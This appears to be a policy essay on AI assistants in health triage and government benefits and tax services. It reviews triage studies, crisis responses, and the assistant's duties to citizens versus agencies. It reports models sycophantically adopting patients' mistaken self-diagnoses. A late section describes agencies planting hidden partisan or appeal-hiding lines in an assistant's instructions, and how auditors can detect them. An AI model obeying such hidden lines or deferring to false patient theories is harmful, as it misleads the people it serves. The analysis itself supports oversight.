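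The largest of the newer studies suggests that part of the problem is fixable. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version let people lead the conversation. The other four interviewed them before listing possible diagnoses, and their lists were on average 27.57% more accurate. For these comparisons, a list counted as accurate if one of its five diagnoses matched what a doctor had told the patient.

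The participants had real symptoms and described them in their own words, so the study answers the worry that patients leave things out. It did not measure whether people understood the list or went to the right place in time, so it does not address the other half of Bean's result. An accurate list of diagnoses can also mislead if the dangerous condition is fourth and the patient believes the first.

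The evidence on how well newer models judge urgency is hard to interpret. The result in Digital Health's headline comes from a study in which ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this figure rests on only four case descriptions, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis, each in 16 variations. The test also required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions.

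Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the basic version of the four cases on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% of the time when they answered in ordinary prose, although all of those prose answers told the patient to see someone the same day. In 60% of the prose answers, the model made going to an emergency department depend on something it had asked the patient to check or report. The team considers this normal for a chatbot. It is reasonable if the patient can do the check and replies, but dangerous if a frightened man with asthma reads "same day" and closes the chat.

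Stronger models therefore make good triage more likely, but an agency still has to show that its own patients get the right care. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises some evidence of this kind, from a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at both the care patients intended to seek and the care they sought. In that study, using an AI symptom checker made patients less uncertain and their use of health services more appropriate.

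### How safe are the public symptom checkers?

The most comprehensive safety study of a publicly run tool, Finland's Omaolo, is *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* (Liu, Kaila and Koskela, 2024). At 18 Finnish health centres, 877 patients completed an Omaolo questionnaire, and a nurse who had not seen the result then assessed them. Liu and colleagues conclude that 97.6% of Omaolo's assessments were safe.

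That figure depends on a generous definition of "safe". Omaolo agreed exactly with the nurse in 471 cases (53.7%), was more cautious in 255 and less cautious in 151. Of those 151 patients, 130 got advice that was one level less urgent than the nurse's, which the study counts as safe. The remaining 21, or 2.4% of all patients, were people whom the nurse considered urgent and Omaolo did not. If all 21 were among the 344 patients whom nurses judged to need urgent treatment, Omaolo may have misdirected about one urgent patient in 16.

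A panel reviewed the 21 cases and found no sign that the advice had compromised anyone's safety, but five of the panel's nine members worked on Omaolo's development. The study tested the 2018 version, and its patients had already come to a health centre, so it could not include anyone who stayed at home because of the checker's advice.

Alamoudi and colleagues searched for every study of AI triage with real primary care patients and found only four that met their criteria. All four tools followed fixed rules, so the evidence on public triage is about an older kind of tool than many health services now want to introduce. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%, though the studies defined these differently. None of the studies measured harm to patients or checked whether the tool worked equally well for different groups.

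The closest thing to a clinical test of a generative system took place at one American hospital. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety reasons, but corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

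Human triage also fails. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on real cases in which earlier triage had gone wrong and someone had reported it to the authorities. The checker's advice was accurate in 91% of these cases and safe in 94%. The test can't show whether the checker is better than human triage overall, because it includes no cases that the earlier triage got right, but it suggests that a second check of a different kind could catch some mistakes.

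Reducing under-triage usually means accepting more false alarms. One of the four tools in the review, an American self-triage service for COVID-19, correctly identified 87.5% of the people who later went to an emergency department and 76.2% of those who did not. If 10 in every 1,000 users had an emergency, a tool with those rates would find about 9 of them and send about 236 other people to hospital. Most users told to go to hospital would not have an emergency, and some would learn to disregard the advice. In the American study, 53% of the people the tool sent to emergency care had not gone within 48 hours.

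### Emergency questions first, then the rest

A doctor who heard only "I have a headache and I haven't slept" would ask questions before recommending anything. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor reached from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one. An assistant can't examine anybody, so it depends even more on the questions it asks.

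Patients seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 people, who valued these questions even when they delayed the chatbot's answer by several turns.

A health service can have doctors approve a list of questions in advance instead of letting the model invent them. In Breda's experiment, the versions that used standard questions from medical training were 77.5% accurate and those that chose their own were 72.1% accurate, which was not a significant difference. The model can put the approved questions in plain language and interpret the replies. The list would include a question about recent pregnancy for any woman of childbearing age with a severe headache.

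An assistant should also check for emergencies from the first message, because somebody with crushing chest pain should not have to answer ten questions before being told to get help. Omaolo first looks for alarming symptoms and, if it finds any, tells the person to contact the nearest emergency department immediately. An assistant could reply to the new mother, "Have you given birth in the last six weeks? If so, a severe headache can be an emergency. Ring your maternity unit or 111 now."

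*CARE-Bench* (2026) points out that tests of triage usually score only the final urgency category. They can therefore miss a muddled reply. If one message mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and questions, a worried reader may act on whichever part she prefers. When there is a sign of an emergency, the reply should contain only the instruction and the right phone number. In one conversation from Bean's British study, the model gave a participant part of an American phone number and also Australia's emergency line. An agency can prevent this by having its software insert the number.

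### Reassurance with conditions

People often ask a health assistant to confirm that nothing is wrong. Some of Bean's participants did this with a closed question, such as "Could this be related to stress?" The answer is nearly always yes, but that leaves out what else it could be. Language models make this worse when they agree too readily. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that models adopted patients' mistaken explanations and changed their diagnoses, even when a patient blamed an unrelated organ. So when the new mother says she is only tired, the assistant should treat this as her theory and still ask about her eyesight.

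Reassurance is also one of the main things people get from these tools. In *Factors Influencing the Use of Online Symptom Checkers in the United Kingdom*, a survey, 69.2% of respondents found symptom checkers reassuring and 79.2% trusted their triage. That is harmless if the advice is right, but if it is wrong, a worried person who would have rung a doctor may wait until morning. People can't tell from the fluency of the advice that it is wrong, as *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* points out. The model in that Japanese test sounded sensible but repeatedly failed to respond to danger signs with urgent advice.

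Doctors deal with this through safety-netting, which means telling patients what should make them come back, and when. An assistant can do it in two sentences: "This sounds like a tension headache. If it hasn't gone by tomorrow evening, or your sight blurs or you feel confused, ring 111 even though this chat suggested rest." Without the last clause, people may feel they have already had their answer. For the same reason, an assistant that recommends self-care should still give people a way to reach a nurse.

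The assistant should say plainly when a judgement belongs to a clinician. Such judgements include anything that needs an examination or a test, a change to a prescribed dose, and cases where the person's answers fit both a harmless cause and a dangerous one. Under the earlier rule for answering or referring, a wrong answer here would do so much harm that even a small doubt should lead to a referral. But "consult a doctor" is too vague, since Bean's participants mostly underestimated urgency. The assistant should say who the person needs to see and by when, for example, "I can't tell whether this is serious. A doctor needs to see you today."

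Referring patients to a clinician only works if one is available. In England, patients sent 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier. If an assistant refers every doubtful case to a practice with no free appointments, patients just join another queue, and they may take the wait as a sign that their problem is not urgent.

### When someone tells a benefits assistant they want to die

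Any agency's assistant can have users who are in danger. In October 2025, OpenAI said that 1.2 million people a week disclosed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, according to *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*. That was about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. At the same rate, 300 of a benefits assistant's 200,000 weekly users would disclose suicidal thoughts. The true number could be lower, since people confide less in a government, or higher, since many people seeking benefits have just lost an income.

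Suppose a man writes, "You've stopped my money and I can't see the point of going on." The assistant should stop asking about his claim and reply with something like this:

"You've written that you can't see the point of going on, and that matters more than the form. Are you thinking of ending your life? If you're in danger now, ring 999. You can ring Samaritans free on 116 123 at any hour. I'm an automated assistant and nobody else is reading this yet, but I can connect you to a member of staff."

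Asking a user directly about suicide may alarm officials, who fear putting the idea into someone's head. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014 and found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about them. Telling the user that nobody is reading his messages is just as important, since he may otherwise wait for an official to reply.

A fixed banner that appears when the software detects certain words is not enough. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the hospital's own account of the ChatGPT Health study, reports that the chatbot's crisis alerts appeared more reliably for users at lower risk of suicide than for those who described how they planned to hurt themselves. Agencies should test their assistants with messages clinicians have written, including indirect ones like this man's.

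They should also check what their other filters do, because the crisis check has to run before the privacy check. GOV.UK Chat, at least in the version of October 2025, rejects any message that contains a phone number before a model sees it. An assistant with such a filter could respond to "I can't go on, please ring me on this number" with a notice about personal data.

The agency needs trained staff who can take over from the assistant within minutes, and an arrangement with a crisis service for when they are off duty. If nobody is available, the assistant must say so and not offer a transfer. An assistant that gives the man a helpline number and closes the chat treats the agency's mistake as his medical problem. A helpline can listen to him, but only the benefit office can find out why his payment stopped and issue an emergency one, so the staff who take over need the power to do both.

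Danger can also come from someone else in the home. If a woman tells a tax assistant that her husband controls her money and hits her, it should ask whether she can talk safely before saying anything else, and show her how to clear the conversation. It should not offer to text her, because her husband might read the message.

### Should the assistant alert the authorities?

An agency may want its software to alert the police or an ambulance service automatically whenever somebody mentions suicide. If a man has taken an overdose and stops replying, an alert could save his life, and the agency would not want to explain why it had his address and did nothing.

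But most alerts would be false. Suppose 100,000 people use an assistant and 100 of them are in immediate danger. If the software detects 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces 90 true alerts and 999 false ones. The police would make about 11 mistaken visits for every justified one. Some of those mistaken visits would be to people who had typed "this form is killing me", and others to people for whom a police visit is itself dangerous.

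Automatic alerts may also stop people from speaking. A mother may fear that social workers will take her children, and a migrant may fear for his visa. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for public-service assistants, but it could mean that alerts help fewer people than offers of help would. Suppose 100 people in danger would confide in an assistant that only offered help, and 30 of them would accept it. Suppose also that an automatic alert would help half of those who confide. If more than 40 of the 100 kept quiet because of the alert, it would help fewer than 30 people.

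It is better for the software to alert a trained member of staff, who reads the conversation, tries to talk to the person and calls the emergency services if there is an immediate danger to life. The assistant should explain this plainly when the subject comes up, so that nobody first learns of it when someone arrives at their door. It should ask where the person is only when someone may need to go there. The agency should keep what the person said out of the decision on their claim unless they want it considered, because people who suspect that the benefit office will use their despair to judge their fitness for work have good reason to say nothing.

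## Whom should the assistant serve when citizen and agency want different things?

A benefit office and a claimant often want the same thing, such as a form that is complete the first time. But the office may want fewer calls, fewer claims and more fraud detected. A tax authority wants revenue. The claimant may want a payment nobody has mentioned, a way to dispute a bill, or an answer about her earnings that isn't recorded in her file. Because the agency writes the assistant's instructions, it can settle these conflicts in its own favour without telling anyone.

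In 2025, 56 US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to the Beeck Center's *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*. The centre, part of Georgetown University, argues that a significant share of government AI is used to look for fraud, non-compliance and other risks. Eligible Americans miss out on more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the benefits are so hard to claim. The inventory covers far more than assistants, and an agency can catch fraud and still help people claim. But an agency that counts only the fraud it catches may not notice the people its assistant failed to help.

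### What it costs to claim

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, two American scholars of public policy, call the effort of dealing with the state "administrative burden". Its learning costs are the effort of finding out that a benefit exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the time and money people spend on forms, documents, journeys and queues. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a loss of control over one's life. The Digital Government Hub's *Administrative Burden*, a summary of the article that developed the idea, adds that governments often create such burdens deliberately, as a form of "hidden politics". A government can make a benefit harder to claim instead of cutting it openly.

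An assistant can lower or raise each of these burdens. For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens*, Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Americans who had dealt with the food aid programme and been rejected at least once. Each tried a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had given an official policy manual.

The model made official letters easier to understand by explaining them in plain language, but people also had to learn what was safe to type. One participant was used to emailing details like case numbers to caseworkers, but would probably have phoned to ask before giving a case number to the AI.

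The participants also hoped that complying with requirements would take less work. One described sending a year of income records and then having to send another 24 months' worth. An assistant could prevent this delay by checking documents before submission. However, checking the assistant's answers is also work. Some participants would have looked for the official page or phoned the office, while five accepted the answers without checking.

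Several participants expected to feel less embarrassed with software. "You can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care," one said. Others feared that AI would apply the rules more strictly than a caseworker, or thought they would miss having someone listen to them. The ten participants came from a Reddit forum, nine had a degree, and they were reacting to a demonstration, so the study identifies possible drawbacks but doesn't show how common they are.

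In *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas*, Webb describes how a British government team uses the three costs to think of new features for AI agents. An agency that wanted fewer claims could use the same list to make claiming harder. Its assistant could do this without lying, by answering each question exactly as asked and mentioning nothing else. Webb notes that such burdens already fall hardest on people with the fewest resources, so this would harm them most.

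### Voice, adviser or impartial official?

One view is that the assistant should faithfully represent the agency. An elected legislature makes the rules, ministers answer for the agency that applies them, and voters can remove the ministers. Nobody elected the assistant or the company that trained its model. If the assistant decided that a policy was too harsh and helped people avoid it, it would be making policy in millions of conversations. But an agency's wishes can also conflict with the law. For example, a manager who hides a benefit to save money defies the legislature that created it.

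Others would make the assistant the citizen's adviser, because the agency has lawyers, records and experienced staff, while the person facing it often has no help. One of Jo's participants had no lease to prove his housing costs, and a caseworker suggested another kind of proof. Another participant wanted a chatbot to give similar help by pointing out which expenses people could deduct to qualify for more.

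An adviser has to keep a person's secrets and sometimes oppose the agency, and people cannot count on an agency's own assistant to do either. If it sounds like a lawyer, they may confide in it as they would in one. People could use their own AI agents instead, but *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) warns that governments may then face surges in demand, and that their countermeasures could make access less equitable. People without a good agent would still depend on the agency's assistant.

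The assistant could also act as an impartial official, who has to apply the law whether it favours the agency or the citizen. Such an official collects what people owe and tells them what they are entitled to. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who spent eight months doing fieldwork in an American anti-poverty agency, argues that we expect front-line officials to remain sensitive to several values at once (Zacka 2018). *When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka 2017) describes three types of official who fail at this: the indifferent, the enforcer and the caregiver. An assistant would resemble the enforcer if it served only the agency, the caregiver if it served only the claimant, and the indifferent official if it answered only the literal question.

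Human officials feel pulled between the citizen and the agency. The University of Michigan Press page for *Cops, Teachers, Counselors*, a book by Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno, describes "state-agent" and "citizen-agent" narratives that shape front-line workers' judgements. In their stories, the workers often did most for people they considered deserving. An assistant that acted as an adviser might likewise do more for people whose messages made them seem sympathetic, which is a reason to prefer the role of impartial official. But the agency fills gaps in the law when it writes the assistant's instructions, so someone outside the agency has to check whether the assistant is impartial.

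The three positions lead to different behaviour in four common cases:

| Case | Agency's voice | Citizen's adviser | Impartial official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks about one benefit and plainly qualifies for another | Mentions it if the agency wants it to | Mentions it and looks for more | Mentions it |
| A debtor asks whether to contest a bill | Explains how to pay and how to appeal | Judges the chances and helps write the appeal | Explains the grounds, costs and deadline |
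| A claimant mentions undeclared work | Passes it on | Keeps it confidential | Warns him before he says more, and explains how to declare it |
| Someone asks how to complain | Gives the official procedure | Helps write the complaint | Gives the procedure and any outside body that can review it |

### The benefit nobody asked about

Suppose the new mother tells an assistant that she receives Universal Credit and that this is her first child, then asks about Child Benefit. If she lives in England, she probably also qualifies for the Sure Start Maternity Grant, a single payment of £500 that she must claim within six months of the birth. If the assistant explains only Child Benefit, its answer may be accurate, but she may not find out about the grant in time to claim it.

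Much larger sums can depend on an option the claimant doesn't know about. An American widow can sometimes take a benefit based on her late husband's earnings and let her own pension grow until she is 70. According to an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, staff must explain the advantages and disadvantages of filing, but the claimant alone decides.

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Widow(er) Beneficiaries Potentially Eligible for Higher Monthly Benefit Amounts* (2026) reviewed the cases of 50 randomly chosen people who had started widow(er)'s and retirement benefits in the same month. In 37 cases, staff had not recorded whether they had explained the option to delay the retirement claim. The auditors estimate from this sample that 5,367 people could have received $113.8 million more by delaying. One widow received $1,826 a month from the two benefits combined. She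 could have received the same amount from the widow's benefit alone and still had the option of receiving $2,757 a month from age 70.

The auditors stress that staff may have explained all this without recording it. Social Security will not reopen the 37 cases, partly because a missing record does not prove that the conversation never took place. An assistant could prevent that uncertainty by keeping a transcript and holding the claim until the claimant had seen both options and chosen one.

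German law requires social benefit offices to offer some advice unasked. *Die Beratungspflicht gemäß § 14 SGB I* (2021), a briefing by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that the duty to advise normally begins when somebody asks. Once a case is under way, the office must also point out any option so clearly useful that a sensible person would probably take it. It does not have to find the best possible result for everyone or search existing files for people who might need advice. If the office gives wrong advice, or fails to give advice it should have given, the legal remedy can include treating a late claim as if it had arrived on time.

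An assistant could follow the same rule, using the facts a person has already typed. The new mother has mentioned Universal Credit and a first child, so it should tell her about the grant. The exemption from searching files makes sense for busy clerks, but less so for software, which can search them with little effort. A legislature could require agencies to look for people who are missing out, though it would first have to decide how much of their personal data the software may read.

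### A bill that may be wrong

TIGTA reports that a taxpayer who has proved her identity can set up a payment plan in the US tax service's live chats about debts. If she asks whether she should contest the bill, an assistant that only makes paying easier could lead her to lose a legal right. A taxpayer who receives a notice of deficiency, a formal statement that she owes more tax, normally has 90 days to challenge it in Tax Court without paying first. If she misses the deadline, she usually has to pay and then seek a refund.

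Contesting a bill is worth it on average if the amount a citizen would save by winning, multiplied by her chance of winning, is greater than the cost in fees and lost time. If she could save $2,000 and contesting would cost $300, she needs a chance of more than 15%. An adviser would estimate her chance for her, but the agency's assistant should not, because the agency gains if she gives up. The assistant can give her the grounds for a challenge, the deadline and the cost, tell her how often similar challenges succeed, and direct her to independent help. The agency can check that the assistant is even-handed by comparing the number of steps it takes to pay with the number it takes to object.

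### Before someone admits to undeclared work

A man on benefits writes, "I've been doing a few cash shifts at weekends. Does that matter?" He may be trying to put things right, but he may also have given the benefit office evidence against himself in a chat window that felt private. One of Jo's participants expected to feel "watched less" when talking to an AI. That feeling would help people ask embarrassing questions, but it would also make an assistant an effective way to collect admissions.

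The man would learn from GOV.UK Chat's privacy notice that the chatbot cannot see his records. He also needs to know who can read the logs, which the government keeps for 12 months, and whether they can use them against him. British data protection law lets public bodies withhold some information about how they use personal data if disclosing it would make it harder to detect crime or collect tax. So if an agency says only that it uses conversations to improve its service, he cannot assume that investigators will never read them.

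Other people can see a conversation too. Auditors at TIGTA read chat transcripts from 40 tax service employees and found that 24 of them had handled several chats at once. Twelve of the 24 worked on another chat while they had one open with a taxpayer who had already proved her identity, which risked sending one person's tax details to someone else. American law forbids disclosing tax records to unauthorised people, but it does not stop the tax service from using what a taxpayer tells it.

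The man could also miss out on a lower penalty. The British tax authority charges lower penalties to people who disclose a mistake before the authority finds out. Someone who confesses to a chatbot may believe he has disclosed his mistake, although no official has received the disclosure. The authority could then use the log against him without lowering his penalty.

The assistant should therefore warn people when the conversation turns to something that could be used against them. If the benefit office runs it, it might say:

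"Before you tell me more, you should know that this office keeps our conversation and may use it to check your claim. You can ask how earnings affect your benefit without telling me about your own. If you have earned money, you must report it, and I can show you how. You can talk to a free advice service in confidence first."

The warning could help cheats, but it also reminds him that he must declare his earnings, and the office can still find undeclared work in other ways, such as comparing claims with payroll records. An office that searched every conversation for admissions would catch some people at first. Once the practice became known, people who wanted to follow the rules would be afraid to ask about them.

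Explaining how to complain ought to be much easier, since all three positions require it. Yet the tax service's chatbot asked people only whether its information had been helpful and gave them no space to write anything. The service has since asked its vendor to add one. An agency should also let people complain about the assistant without going through it.

### Party messages through an official channel

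As a government shutdown approached in September 2025, the US Education Department gave its staff a template for out-of-office emails. The template said the department could not respond "due to a lapse in appropriations", meaning that Congress had not approved its funding. On 1 October, the department's deputy chief of staff for operations replaced the message in the accounts of employees on unpaid leave, without asking them. The new version blamed "Democrat Senators" for blocking a funding bill and was written in the first person, as if by each employee. One employee who still had access restored the neutral message, but the system kept sending the partisan one.

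A union sued, and the department changed the message to the third person but kept the blame. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. U.S. Department of Education*, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 7 November 2025 that the department had violated the employees' right to free speech by making them appear to endorse a political message. He said politicians could blame whomever they liked, but could not use civil servants as "their unwilling spokespeople". The court permanently banned the department from adding partisan language to such emails. As of late July 2026, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for the case listed no appeal.

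This ruling depends on readers believing that a named employee wrote or accepted the message, so it might not stop a partisan assistant, whose answers have no named sender. In a footnote, the judge doubted that an IT worker told by an agency to put a partisan banner on its website could make the same claim, since visitors would not think the banner expressed that worker's views.

Agencies did put up such banners. *Trump administration uses taxpayer dollars to blame Democrats for government shutdown* (Bond, McLaughlin and Fowler, 2025) describes one on the housing department's website that blamed "the Radical Left". The housing secretary, Scott Turner, said the banner simply told Americans what was going on, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump officials face complaint over website banners blaming shutdown on Democrats*.

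The campaign group Common Cause (2025) argued that these messages broke a different rule, which bars agencies from spending public money on "publicity or propaganda" and does not depend on employees' rights. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published a request for an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In March 2026, a letter from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) described a related GAO review of a Homeland Security video as ongoing.

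According to Common Cause, the GAO treats material as purely partisan only if it has no connection at all with the agency's official functions. An assistant's answer that correctly explained why a payment was late and then blamed a political party might not count, because most of it would be official business.

### One line of hidden instructions

An agency could do the same thing to an assistant by adding a line such as "If anyone asks about delays, explain that opposition senators caused them" to its instructions, which users never see. The accusation would be harder to recognise than the partisan email, which used the same words every time, because a language model would phrase it differently in each conversation and make it only when somebody asked about delays. No employee would find the message under her own name, change it back or join a lawsuit over it.

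The instruction could also be less obviously political, such as "Do not mention appeals unless the user asks." That would probably reduce the number of appeals without making the assistant say anything false.

It would also be hard to find out who was responsible. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) argues that when responsibility disappears after an agency introduces AI, the cause is how people designed the organisation, not AI itself. An agency can prevent this by having a named official approve each change to the assistant's instructions.

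An agency can also publish the assistant's instructions. For the Icelandic referendum service, Einarsson and colleagues printed the full instructions for both versions they tested. An agency could do the same, include the date of every change, and show an outside auditor any lines it must keep secret for security. A partisan line would then be embarrassing to add. But the published text might not match the instructions in use, and an agency could also introduce bias through its choice of official pages or a filter on the answers.

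Outside auditors should therefore have access to the running system and test it with questions of their own. If a hidden line affects a share *q* of answers, the chance that *n* randomly chosen questions reveal it at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the line affects 2% of answers, 100 questions have an 87% chance of triggering it at least once, and 150 have a 95% chance. Auditors still have to recognise the bias. They can make this easier by asking the same question twice with the parties' names swapped, or by asking about refused claims and counting how many answers mention the right to appeal.

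The model developer's rules offer some protection. Anthropic's ban on turning Claude against its users should cover an instruction to hide appeal rights. A rule about honesty might not stop the Education Department's message, because the House really had passed the funding bill and the bias lay in how the message assigned blame. Anthropic cannot see GOV.UK Chat's conversations, so it relies on Claude having learned to refuse such instructions there.

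### Duties that all three positions share

An assistant must not deceive people, even if its only role is to speak for the agency. The legislature has not authorized the agency to mislead people about the law, so an assistant that misleads them is not speaking faithfully for the agency. It also must not let a claimant believe that a conversation is private when investigators can read it.

Hiding appeal rights is wrong for the same reason. The legislature that gave the agency the power to refuse a claim also gave the claimant the right to challenge the refusal. When an assistant explains a refusal or a bill, it should tell the person how to challenge it and by when, even if they don't ask. An agency that serves governments of any party should also keep its assistant out of party politics, because the assistant speaks for an office that will remain after its current ministers leave.

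Other duties depend on which position an agency takes. These include mentioning benefits that a person has not asked about, judging whether an appeal would succeed, helping to write it, and keeping admissions from investigators. The impartial official is the best model for a public body, if that role includes something like the German duty to point out obvious options. People who need someone on their side should have an adviser the agency does not control, and the assistant should tell them how to find one.
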